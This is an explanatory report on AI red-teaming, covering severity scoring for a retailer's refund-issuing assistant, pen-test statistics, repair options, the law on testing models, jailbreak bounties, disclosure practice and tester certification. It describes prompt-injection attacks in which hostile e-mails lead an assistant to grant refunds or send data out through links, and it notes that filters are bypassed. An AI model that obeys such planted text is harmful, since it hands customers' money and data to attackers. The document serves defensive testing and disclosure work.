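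These are reasonable ratings for the retailer's two assistants:

| Feature | Read-only assistant | Assistant with refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Breadth and power of its tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural language controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses information about its surroundings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Varies in its behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Is hard to trace or explain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
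| Keeps a memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes identity or role | 0 | 0 |
| Works with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Modifies itself | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum, F** | **3.5** | **5** |

With the default multipliers, the two scores are

- Read-only: 5.3 + (10 − 5.3) × 0.35 × 0.97 = 6.9 (Medium)
- With refunds: 7.1 + (10 − 7.1) × 0.50 × 0.97 = 8.5 (High)

The ranking is right, but AIVSS contributed nothing to it. The CVSS scores were already 1.8 points apart, and AIVSS narrowed the gap to 1.6. The read-only assistant gained slightly more points for its abilities as an agent because its lower base score left more room below 10.

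### Objections to a single number

That last result follows from the formula, which adds most where the underlying flaw does least. A completely harmless flaw in the assistant with refunds, with a CVSS score of 0, would get 4.9 and count as Medium. OWASP's ten worked examples show the same squeeze towards the top. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, while their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. A company that wants to know what to repair first gets little help from a list on which everything is urgent. (OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so a typical report might spread out more.)

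AIVSS does not solve the problem of variable success either. OWASP argues that testers of agents should think in terms of probability, but the AIVSS formula has no term for how often an attack works. It only rates how much the agent's behaviour varies, and more variation raises the score. If the assistant that can issue refunds obeyed every hostile e-mail, its rating for variation would drop from 1 to 0 and its score from 8.5 to 8.2.

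Another objection is statistical, and OWASP partly accepts it. The ratings indicate order but do not measure amounts. The formula gives a lasting memory the same weight as the power to run commands on a company's servers, though nobody has shown that the two add equal danger. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. It still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because those scores fall in different bands.

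Too much depends on the boundary between severity levels, because a small disagreement between testers can move a finding across it. If a second tester gives the read-only assistant's memory a 1 instead of 0.5, the score rises from 6.9 to 7.1, and the finding moves from Medium to High.

The best reply to these objections is that a company with 500 open findings has to rank them, and without a shared scale the ranking will depend on which tester writes most alarmingly. Filling in the ten ratings also requires the tester to find out what the agent can do, which is worth knowing even if the final number is doubtful. OWASP describes its lowest value for M as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report their experience.

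OWASP is also working on a companion method based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the numerical score with a short series of questions that lead to a decision. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already answered some of these questions for EchoLeak in June 2025. It found no exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total. Those answers are more useful for deciding what to do than a choice between scores of 7.5 and 9.3.

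The retailer also needs to know the success rate and the most an attacker could gain, which a manager can act on without knowing CVSS. If an e-mail works 2% of the time and brings in 49 euros when it does, each one is worth about one euro on average to the sender, who can send thousands.

### What testing firms report

Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026) reports that the testing firm rated 32% of its findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12% of its findings overall. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) gives the overall figure as 13% and adds that Cobalt's clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk findings in language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of application.

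CyberCX (2026), an Australian firm owned by Accenture, reported at least one severe finding (rated high or critical) in half of its penetration tests of AI applications. Its announcement calls this "almost double" the rate for web applications, which summaries of the full *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (Vedeneev and colleagues, 2026) put at 26%. The firm drew on more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers from 2023 to 2025.

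Cobalt's percentages are easy to misread because they depend on how many minor flaws the testers write down. If a conventional test finds 12 high-risk flaws and 88 lesser ones, 12% are high risk. If an AI test finds 12 high-risk flaws and 26 lesser ones, 32% are high risk, though the number of serious flaws is the same. Conventional tests produce many minor findings. In CyberCX's tests of external networks, domain settings and outdated encryption account for about 44% of all findings but less than 1% of the severe ones.

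CyberCX's measure avoids this problem, but "almost double" depends on what AI applications are compared with. They did much better than internal networks, where 71% of tests had a severe finding, and Active Directory, the Microsoft software many companies use to manage staff accounts, where 78% did. The announcement also doesn't give the number of AI tests. If there were only 40, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 65%.

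The clients chose to pay for a test, so they do not represent companies in general. Shadow AI Watch expects companies that never test to be worse, which is plausible. But the sample could also overstate the problem if clients mostly order AI tests for the systems that worry them. Many web applications have already been tested and repaired several times, whereas AI applications are often being tested for the first time, so some of the difference between 50% and 26% may reflect the age of the systems rather than their technology. CyberCX offers a similar explanation, mainly blaming the speed at which companies adopt AI.

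Both firms sell tests, so they gain from alarming figures, and their own testers set the ratings. Even honest testers could produce such figures, because there is less agreement about how to rate a prompt injection than a missing password. *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a third firm, BreachLock, found flaws from OWASP's list of LLM risks in every AI application it tested. The list includes misinformation and excessive permissions, and few applications could avoid every entry, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

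Together, the figures are fair evidence that the AI applications companies now send for testing have more serious flaws than their web applications do, but poor evidence for any particular ratio. Cobalt's 38% is even harder to interpret, because a finding may stay open when nobody knows how to fix it, when the client is waiting for the model's developer, or when the client has decided to accept it.

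### What repair can mean

The quickest repair is a filter. The retailer could block e-mails that look like attacks, but the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked all failed most of the time. A filter on what leaves the system is often better because it does not have to recognise hostile text. If the assistant can never include a web link in a reply, an attacker cannot use a link to carry data out, whatever the e-mail contained. The assistant then can't send honest customers a tracking link either, but the retailer could have ordinary software add links from a fixed list.

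Retraining changes the model's behaviour directly and is the closest equivalent to a software patch for a flaw in the model itself. But a retailer that rents its model can usually only ask the developer to retrain it, or pay for further fine-tuning. Training on known attacks also does little to stop new ones. A developer may still find retraining worthwhile, because even a modest improvement reaches every customer at once.

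The retailer can remove permissions itself, probably on the same day. When a technically minor flaw gets most of its score from the agent's abilities, patching the flaw alone would barely lower the score, so OWASP recommends reducing what the agent may do alone, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. Taking away the refund tool turns the second assistant into the first and lowers the score from 8.5 to 6.9. Requiring a clerk to approve every refund would be less drastic. It lowers the rating for acting alone from 1 to 0, but the score only falls to 8.2, or to 5.5 if the tester also counts the clerk as strong protection. How much this helps in practice depends on whether the clerk reads the requests.

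Some flaws need a redesign. CyberCX's testers met applications that kept the user's identity and access rights in the text given to the model, where the right prompt could overwrite them. No filter or training will make that design safe. The fix is to have ordinary software take the customer's identity from the login and limit the database query to that customer's orders. The model then can't retrieve another customer's address, whatever prompt it receives. The payment service's check of refunds against orders works the same way. Redesign takes longer than the other repairs, but programmers can test the result like any other code, and it continues to work when the developer replaces the model.

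Redesign can't remove all the risk, because some of it comes from the job the retailer wants done. An assistant that handles complaints about damaged goods has to approve some refunds without proof. A fraudster with a real order and a convincing story could therefore get a refund, just as he could from a human clerk. The retailer may accept this risk for refunds below 20 euros, with a limit of 500 euros a month, as shops accept some theft. That is a legitimate response to a finding if someone with authority over the money makes the decision and the payment service enforces the limit. The decision also needs a review date, because the success rate it was based on may change with the next model.

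## Permission to test and the disclosure of flaws

The retailer's testers send its assistant fraudulent e-mails, as thieves do, but the testers' work is legal because the system's owner has agreed to it. Getting that agreement was fairly simple when a company ran its own software on its own machines, but up to three companies control parts of the retailer's assistant. The retailer controls the instructions, the mailbox and the refund rules, the developer controls the model, and a cloud host may own the computers that run the retailer's software.

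### Whose permission a test needs

The retailer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. A testing firm that tries to copy the rented model by sending it thousands of queries is attacking the developer, and the retailer's permission would be little help if the developer sued.

A hostile e-mail to the assistant is a harder case because it targets the retailer's refund process but is processed by the developer's model, and the developer's terms may forbid any attempt to bypass the model's restrictions. Before the test, the retailer should get the developer's written consent or find a clause in the developer's policies that lets customers test their own applications. It also needs consent or a similar clause from the cloud host, which will probably be most concerned about heavy traffic that could slow service for other customers.

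The rules of engagement must also cover problems that would not arise in a test of one company's network. The 15,000 hostile e-mails in the test plan would reach the developer under the retailer's name. If the developer suspended the retailer's account, the real assistant would stop working too, so the testers should use a separate account that the developer knows about. The model might also reproduce a stranger's telephone number from its training data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes conduct rules for researchers that would suit this case. The testers would have to stop testing, report the leak immediately and delete every copy.

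The parties must also agree on who may see the findings. Only the developer can repair a flaw in the model, but a contract that makes every finding the retailer's secret would prevent the testers from telling the developer about it. In its bug bounty, GitHub deals with a similar problem by allowing itself to pass the substance of a report to another affected company, but only after it has told the researcher and the other company has promised not to take legal action.

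A retailer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids most of these difficulties. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers favor Meta's Llama models partly because they can attack a local copy without losing an account.

### Computer-misuse law

Researchers who test a system uninvited have no contract to protect them. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and also allows civil lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could sue researchers for using its model in a way it did not intend, though they accept that the legal analysis of attacks on models is complicated.

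In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that people who are entitled to see information do not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who types a forbidden prompt into her own account has therefore probably broken a contract but not the Act. Her legal risk would be greater if the prompt retrieved another customer's order, which she was never entitled to see. Companies do allege that research into their models amounts to hacking, as OpenAI did against the New York Times when the newspaper sued it over copyright.

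In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not stop a developer from suing, and the department could withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues think guaranteed protection from prosecution may require a statute.

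The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access an offence, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then security minister, said the government was looking at adding one. Researchers in Britain still need to rely on the owner's permission unless Parliament changes the law.

### Research that may not count as security

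Suppose an uninvited researcher suspects that the retailer's assistant is less generous to people who write imperfect English. She sends it 200 pairs of complaints, identical except for the grammar, and compares the answers. She is not looking for a security flaw, so the Justice Department's definition does not clearly cover her. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

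However, the researcher has only done what an ordinary customer could do, so she may not need the policy's protection from a hacking charge. The retailer is more likely to close her account, or to accuse her of fraud for inventing the complaints, especially if she keeps a refund.

A researcher who checks whether a model will explain how to make a chemical weapon has a better claim to be doing security research, because she is trying to get past a restriction. But the output itself may be a problem. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly generating certain content, particularly images and video, is illegal in some countries, even for testing. A developer that promises not to sue her still cannot exempt her from criminal law.

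### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions. An existing exemption covers security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another exemption so they could study harmful or undesirable outputs of generative AI, including biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing ones. They argued that section 1201 hindered this work because it forbade circumventing safeguards such as account authentication.

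The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in a decision published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024). The Copyright Office had found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed. This seems right, because a developer can close an account without relying on copyright law. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

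The decision leaves some doubt about whether a jailbreak can violate section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, concluded that the section would not apply to most of the proposed research but might cover certain prompts. It supported an exemption because academics had described the law's chilling effect on their work. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the Justice Department's computer-crime section also supported one. They concede that an exemption would not have been enough, since researchers could still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

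### Developers' terms of service

For most researchers, the immediate obstacle is the developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Developers' terms commonly prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards, whatever the user's motive. The team found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

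Some developers had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the review, concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

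Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney did so most often, and it repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator copied existing work. The evidence about how such suspensions affect research is weaker than the evidence about the written policies. It comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this work despite the risk. The discussions may understate the problem because they didn't include people whom the terms had deterred altogether. But the participants also wanted easier access for themselves, which may have led them to overstate it.

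Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, promising to try not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise is harder to keep because a monitoring system cannot tell a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. They suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval would let research continue without interruption, but a criminal who stole an approved researcher's access key would also escape suspension for a while.

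In 2025 Longpre and a larger group made three further proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules. Developers' disclosure programmes would accept reports of more than security flaws and offer legal protection. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safety restrictions and tests for unintended outputs, which older safe harbours often left out. According to HackerOne's guide for customers,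 a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

The promise binds only the company that makes it, and only for AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the retailer adopted it, the developer of the rented model could still sue a researcher or suspend their account. Adopting the promise also does not expand the list of systems that researchers may attack, so they still have to read each programme's scope.

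Neither the announcement nor the guide names any company that has adopted the safe harbour, so adopters are hard to identify. The announcement mentions Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted it. New HackerOne programmes include the older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Researchers can check whether a company has done so by looking for a badge on its programme page.

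### Coordinated disclosure and CVE identifiers

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately, the supplier gets time to repair it, and publication follows. The usual period is 90 days. Longpre and colleagues would have researchers keep the details confidential for that long, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has mediated between researchers and suppliers, so no single supplier can suppress a report indefinitely. (ETSI's standard for AI security has its own requirement to publish a disclosure policy.)

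When a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international catalogue. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says the identifier lets professionals confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Approved organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, often for flaws in their own products. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

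The system works well for prompt injection flaws in versioned software. A record reproduced by GCVE describes one in the enterprise edition of GitLab, a software development platform, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Customers can check their installed version against those numbers, which they could not do for EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's hosted Copilot.

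Flaws in the model itself are more controversial. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE identifier is useful only if it helps someone find and fix a particular weakness. If anyone with unrestricted access can extract or fool any model, a separate identifier for each model adds nothing. The company makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models, because users can identify the poisoned file and stop using it.

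The argument is convincing for model extraction but less so for jailbreaks, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another, as often happened in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. If a downloadable model has a serious weakness that its next version resists, users who know this can upgrade. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has some interest in keeping them out of the catalogue.

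The CVE Program has so far leaned towards NVIDIA's view. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 1 October describe a draft guide from its AI working group on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not models.

AI has also put pressure on the disclosure system by making conventional flaws easier to find. A 90-day deadline works only if someone has time to write the repair. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of repairs to only 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have repaired other flaws without Anthropic knowing.

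### The National Vulnerability Database after April 2026

NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists every CVE record. NIST once aimed to enrich each record by adding a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff could not keep up, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) therefore began to prioritize certain flaws. The others remain in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for immediate enrichment.

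Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists three priority groups: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. The critical group includes operating systems, web browsers and backup software, but has no category for AI models or assistants. NIST's own notice does not mention AI flaws. A flaw in an AI product therefore gets priority only if it fits one of the three groups, for example because a federal agency uses the product. A flaw in a little-known tool for building shop assistants would probably have to wait, though any user can e-mail NIST to ask for an analysis.

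NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation submitting a record has already supplied one. If Microsoft reported EchoLeak today, readers would normally see only the company's score and not the database's lower one. Other suppliers may be tempted to score their own products more leniently than Microsoft did. The new rules do not affect jailbreaks that never receive an identifier.

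### Bug bounties for AI models

Most developers pay outsiders to report conventional security flaws but are much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks. The table shows the jailbreak reporting routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions or result |
|---|---|---|
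| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | OpenAI must accept the researcher, who must keep all prompts, outputs, findings and messages secret |
| Anthropic (weapons) | Similar bounty | Researchers need consent to disclose even repaired flaws |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Open, unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5 | No secrecy agreement; researchers may tell other developers, and may publish after agreeing the timing |
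| Google | Feedback button and legal-complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | E-mail address | Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automatic reply |

In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry. Google's top reward for a flaw in its AI products was $20,000 before bonuses, but it did not pay for jailbreaks. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

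Google's reason is that repairing such flaws "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right that repairs take a long time, developers can learn from reports they cannot act on quickly. A feedback button also gives researchers no room to explain their method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for a change, and both work for organisations that research AI safety. Their strongest evidence is the contrast between Anthropic's two programmes. The company launched the open one after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its ability to help with cyberattacks. The open programme shows that a developer can accept reports without demanding permanent silence, at least for cyberattacks. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons, because a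 leaked prompt could do more harm.

### Flaws that many models share

Coordinated disclosure usually starts with a flaw in one supplier's product. But a jailbreak may work on models from a dozen developers, and a researcher who has signed one developer's secrecy agreement may not be free to warn the others. A policy paper summarised by the Knight First Amendment Institute found that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer.

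In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre) introduced FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that follows from the 2025 proposal for a shared system. The researcher fills in six required fields and up to 30 more if relevant, and the tool selects the developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report. It is still a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to accept them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would also grade reports, set a limited period of secrecy and pay rewards from a fund to which developers contribute.

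A clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, many of them still unfixed, that would be very valuable to a thief. Neither proposal emphasises this disadvantage. The organisation would need excellent security, and it should probably delete working prompts once the affected developers have them.

### Whether to publish a flaw that nobody can repair

A publication deadline pushes a supplier to finish a repair. It makes less sense for prompt injection, which developers may never be able to remove completely from language models. After 90 days, the retailer's developer might have blocked the reported e-mail while many close variants still work.

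There is still a good case for publishing some information about attacks. A retailer that does not know about an attack has no reason to take away its assistant's refund tool. Outsiders cannot check a developer's claims of robustness if every successful attack stays secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers have an incentive to understate how serious the reported flaws are. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

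The last argument is weaker than it sounds. A well-funded intelligence service may not need a published jailbreak, but a fraudster or a would-be poisoner with no technical skill might. Publication would save them all the work of finding one, and a prompt that works on several models could remain useful after one developer has blocked it.

Researchers can often withhold the working prompt and still publish useful facts such as the kind of attack, the models affected, the success rate and the permissions that make it dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar compromise for secrecy agreements, which would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a fixed period has passed. Withholding these details would make results harder to reproduce, so an independent tester should confirm them before publication.

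For the retailer, the right time to publish depends more on its own software than on the model. Once the payment service checks every refund against an order, a hostile e-mail claiming a refund for a nonexistent order can do little harm there. The same e-mail may still work on another shop's assistant, so the testers should warn the developer, and through it the other shops, before publishing the wording.

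## Who does the work and how their competence is judged

The retailer has agreed a scope and obtained the developer's consent, but still has to choose a tester. Anyone can call themselves an AI red-teamer. The retailer also can't easily judge the work afterwards, because a short list of findings could mean that the assistant is sound or that the tester is poor.

### Where testers work and what they need to know

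Large developers such as Microsoft have their own testing teams. These testers can examine a model before release and may have access to its parameters and training data, so they need more knowledge of machine learning than most outside testers could use. They also have to tell colleagues when a product isn't ready, which takes a different skill.

Consultancies mostly test applications that clients have built on someone else's model. A consultant testing the retailer's assistant would need to know how web applications, databases and access rights fail, as well as how to write a hostile e-mail. The consultant would also need to stay within the agreed scope and explain the findings to a manager who has never heard of prompt injection.

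Bounty platforms bring in freelancers, who can specialise in one kind of attack because nobody expects them to cover the whole system. The platform has to decide which of them to trust with a client's software, and one way is to rely on exams set by other organisations. Synack (2026), which runs such a platform, announced in June that its programme for testers now included two certificates from CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms.

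Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test leading models. Their staff have to design experiments as well as attacks, so they need to know statistics. The institutes also need outside experts in some fields, such as biologists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is actually dangerous.

Contract workers do much of the repetitive work, such as labelling thousands of outputs as harmful or harmless. They need to know the relevant language and culture well and be able to tolerate disturbing material. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an engineer at an e-commerce company says that companies now hire large outside teams just to review content for compliance.

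The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024 and values their output at about £1.01 billion. These figures do not show how many testers there are, because assurance includes any service that measures or communicates whether an AI system is trustworthy. Job titles do not help either. GIAC, the certification body linked to the training company SANS, gives four examples of emerging roles in AI security, including "AI Governance Lead" and "Quantum-AI Security Specialist", and none is obviously a tester.

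### Whether AI red-teaming is one profession

Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a branch of the red-teaming that security specialists have practised for decades. That field already has rules of engagement, ways of modelling attackers and procedures for disclosure, and extending these to AI would be quicker and cheaper than inventing them again. Security teams have also adapted to other big changes, including the internet and cloud computing.

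Opponents of this view argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. They say that many of its flaws have no fix, and that rules written for ordinary software could hold back such a fast-changing field. They want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI.

Sinha and colleagues answer that security teams already deal with flaws nobody can fix. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, is one example. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases defenders block the known attacks and make new ones harder, much as they now do with prompt injection. This answers the point about repair well, but it is a weaker reply to the worry about ill-fitting rules. Jailbreaks, for instance, have been hard to fit into the CVE catalogue, which was built for software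 with version numbers.

Majumdar and colleagues think that red-teaming has become too narrow. They say it began as a way for armies to question their own plans, and that a team that only attacks a finished model comes too late to question the plans behind it. Before the retailer bought its assistant, a red team that questioned plans might have asked what would happen to customers who could no longer reach a person, which a penetration test would not examine. Majumdar and colleagues would therefore include policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field where the system will be used. They cite research in which most employees who did red-teaming knew little about linguistic, historical or legal matters.

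Such a broad remit is hard to put in a contract. A client can check whether testers sent 300 hostile e-mails, but not whether they questioned every assumption behind a product. Majumdar and colleagues partly address this problem by asking organisations to record each issue, rank it and verify the repair. This gives the work a definite output but doesn't establish when it is finished.

The two positions overlap a good deal. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow more from cybersecurity, and Sinha and colleagues would consult psychologists or chemists when a test covers harms in their fields. They disagree mainly about how central harm without an attacker should be. Sinha and colleagues' main argument, that attackers don't care whether a weak point is in the model or the software, doesn't apply to an honest customer whom the assistant refuses because of her imperfect English. The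 retailer should probably buy both a security test and a separate review by someone who knows its customers and consumer law. One team might do both jobs, but few individuals could, and a single exam would be a poor way to judge competence in both.

### What practitioners say about the job

Practitioners also disagree about the definition of red-teaming. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red-teaming generative AI, or closely with those who did. One outsourced tester described the job as imitating hackers, while an expert in risk management compared it to content moderation. The interviewees came from technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

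Several participants described employers who did not want bad news. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win. Another participant's team found a way to pause the sensors feeding a weather-forecasting system, and its managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four mentioned testing just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. (Many of the counts are out of 15 because the first two interviews were used to refine the questions.) In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. In another workplace, the red team was four part-time interns.

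Other testers had little freedom to look for anything unexpected. The risk-management expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it repeat any of four or five thousand sensitive terms. A harmful answer that avoided all those terms could presumably have passed. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

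The work can also harm the people who do it. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who looked at violent or pornographic output. The same engineer said that reviewing AI-generated pornography had gradually passed from men to women at her company. Men who found it distressing moved or left, and managers thought women less likely to quit. Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams limit such exposure and provide recovery services.

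For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Testers' training affected how they understood the task. Some treated red-teaming as open-ended exploration, and others as sorting outputs into categories. The collections also define harm differently. AdvBench (2023) counts violations of a model's own safety rules, whereas HarmBench (2024) uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. The same model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

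Interviews can reveal pressures that nobody would mention in a test report, but they cannot show how common those pressures are. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and then asked participants to suggest others, so many of the people interviewed may have had the same employers and complaints. The managers who stopped the weather test might have explained the decision differently. Interviews also cannot establish that teams under pressure miss more flaws, because someone would have to test the same systems again to find out. Still, given these accounts, the retailer should ask not only whether its testers are skilled, but also who can stop the test and whether it will see the testers' own draft as well as the final report.

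### Certificates for individual testers

Conventional security testers have an established route to seniority. UK Government Security, for example, sets the level for a senior government penetration tester at chartered status under the UK Cyber Security Council's standard, and lists a CREST certificate in simulated attacks as the learning pathway. Certificates in AI testing are newer and come from competing training companies.

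SANS's *SEC536* is a course on penetration testing of AI systems. GIAC says its new certificates are built around live laboratories and hands-on testing. Not all of them concern attacks on AI, and one is for engineers who automate security work.

OffSec's *AI-300* course takes 50 to 100 hours, costs at least $1,749 and leads to the OSAI+ certificate. It covers attacks on language models, multi-agent systems, retrieval-augmented generation and the underlying infrastructure. The syllabus also includes machine-learning pipelines, and the course is meant for people who already work in security (OffSec, 2026). In the exam, candidates attack AI systems for 24 hours while OffSec supervises them remotely. They then have another 24 hours to submit their documentation, according to OffSec's exam guide.

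Hack The Box, another training company, has a longer exam called the COAE. According to felixbillieres, a blogger who prepared for it, candidates have seven days to carry out a full attack on a simulated company. Hack The Box built the twelve-module preparatory course with Google.

Both exams require candidates to break into something, which tests an attacker better than a multiple-choice paper does. The COAE's seven days leave more time for reconnaissance and for attacks that combine several flaws, so it is probably closer to the retailer's three-week test. But candidates in any such exam know that the examiners have left flaws to find, while the retailer's testers don't know whether there are any. Part of the testers' job is to decide when to stop looking and what they can claim if they find nothing.

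Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* certificate, AIRTA+, comes with a badge that is meant to show recruiters that the holder is in the top 1% of experts in the field. Passing an exam can't establish that unless the examiners know how the rest of the field would have done.

The value of these certificates is mostly unmeasured. An obvious test is to give the same system to holders and non-holders with similar experience and compare the flaws they find. Until somebody does that, the retailer would learn more from one of the tester's past reports, with the client's name removed. The report should include success rates and any gaps in coverage.

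### CREST's two accreditations for firms

CREST opened two accreditations in 2026 with confusingly similar names. Both are for companies, not individual testers.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What CREST assesses | Whether a firm uses AI responsibly in its own testing | Whether a firm can test a client's AI system |
| Opened | 28 July 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
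| First accredited firms | 10, reported on 3 September | 4, reported on 11 November |
| Link to CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation | Optional addition to it | Firms must hold it or apply for both together |

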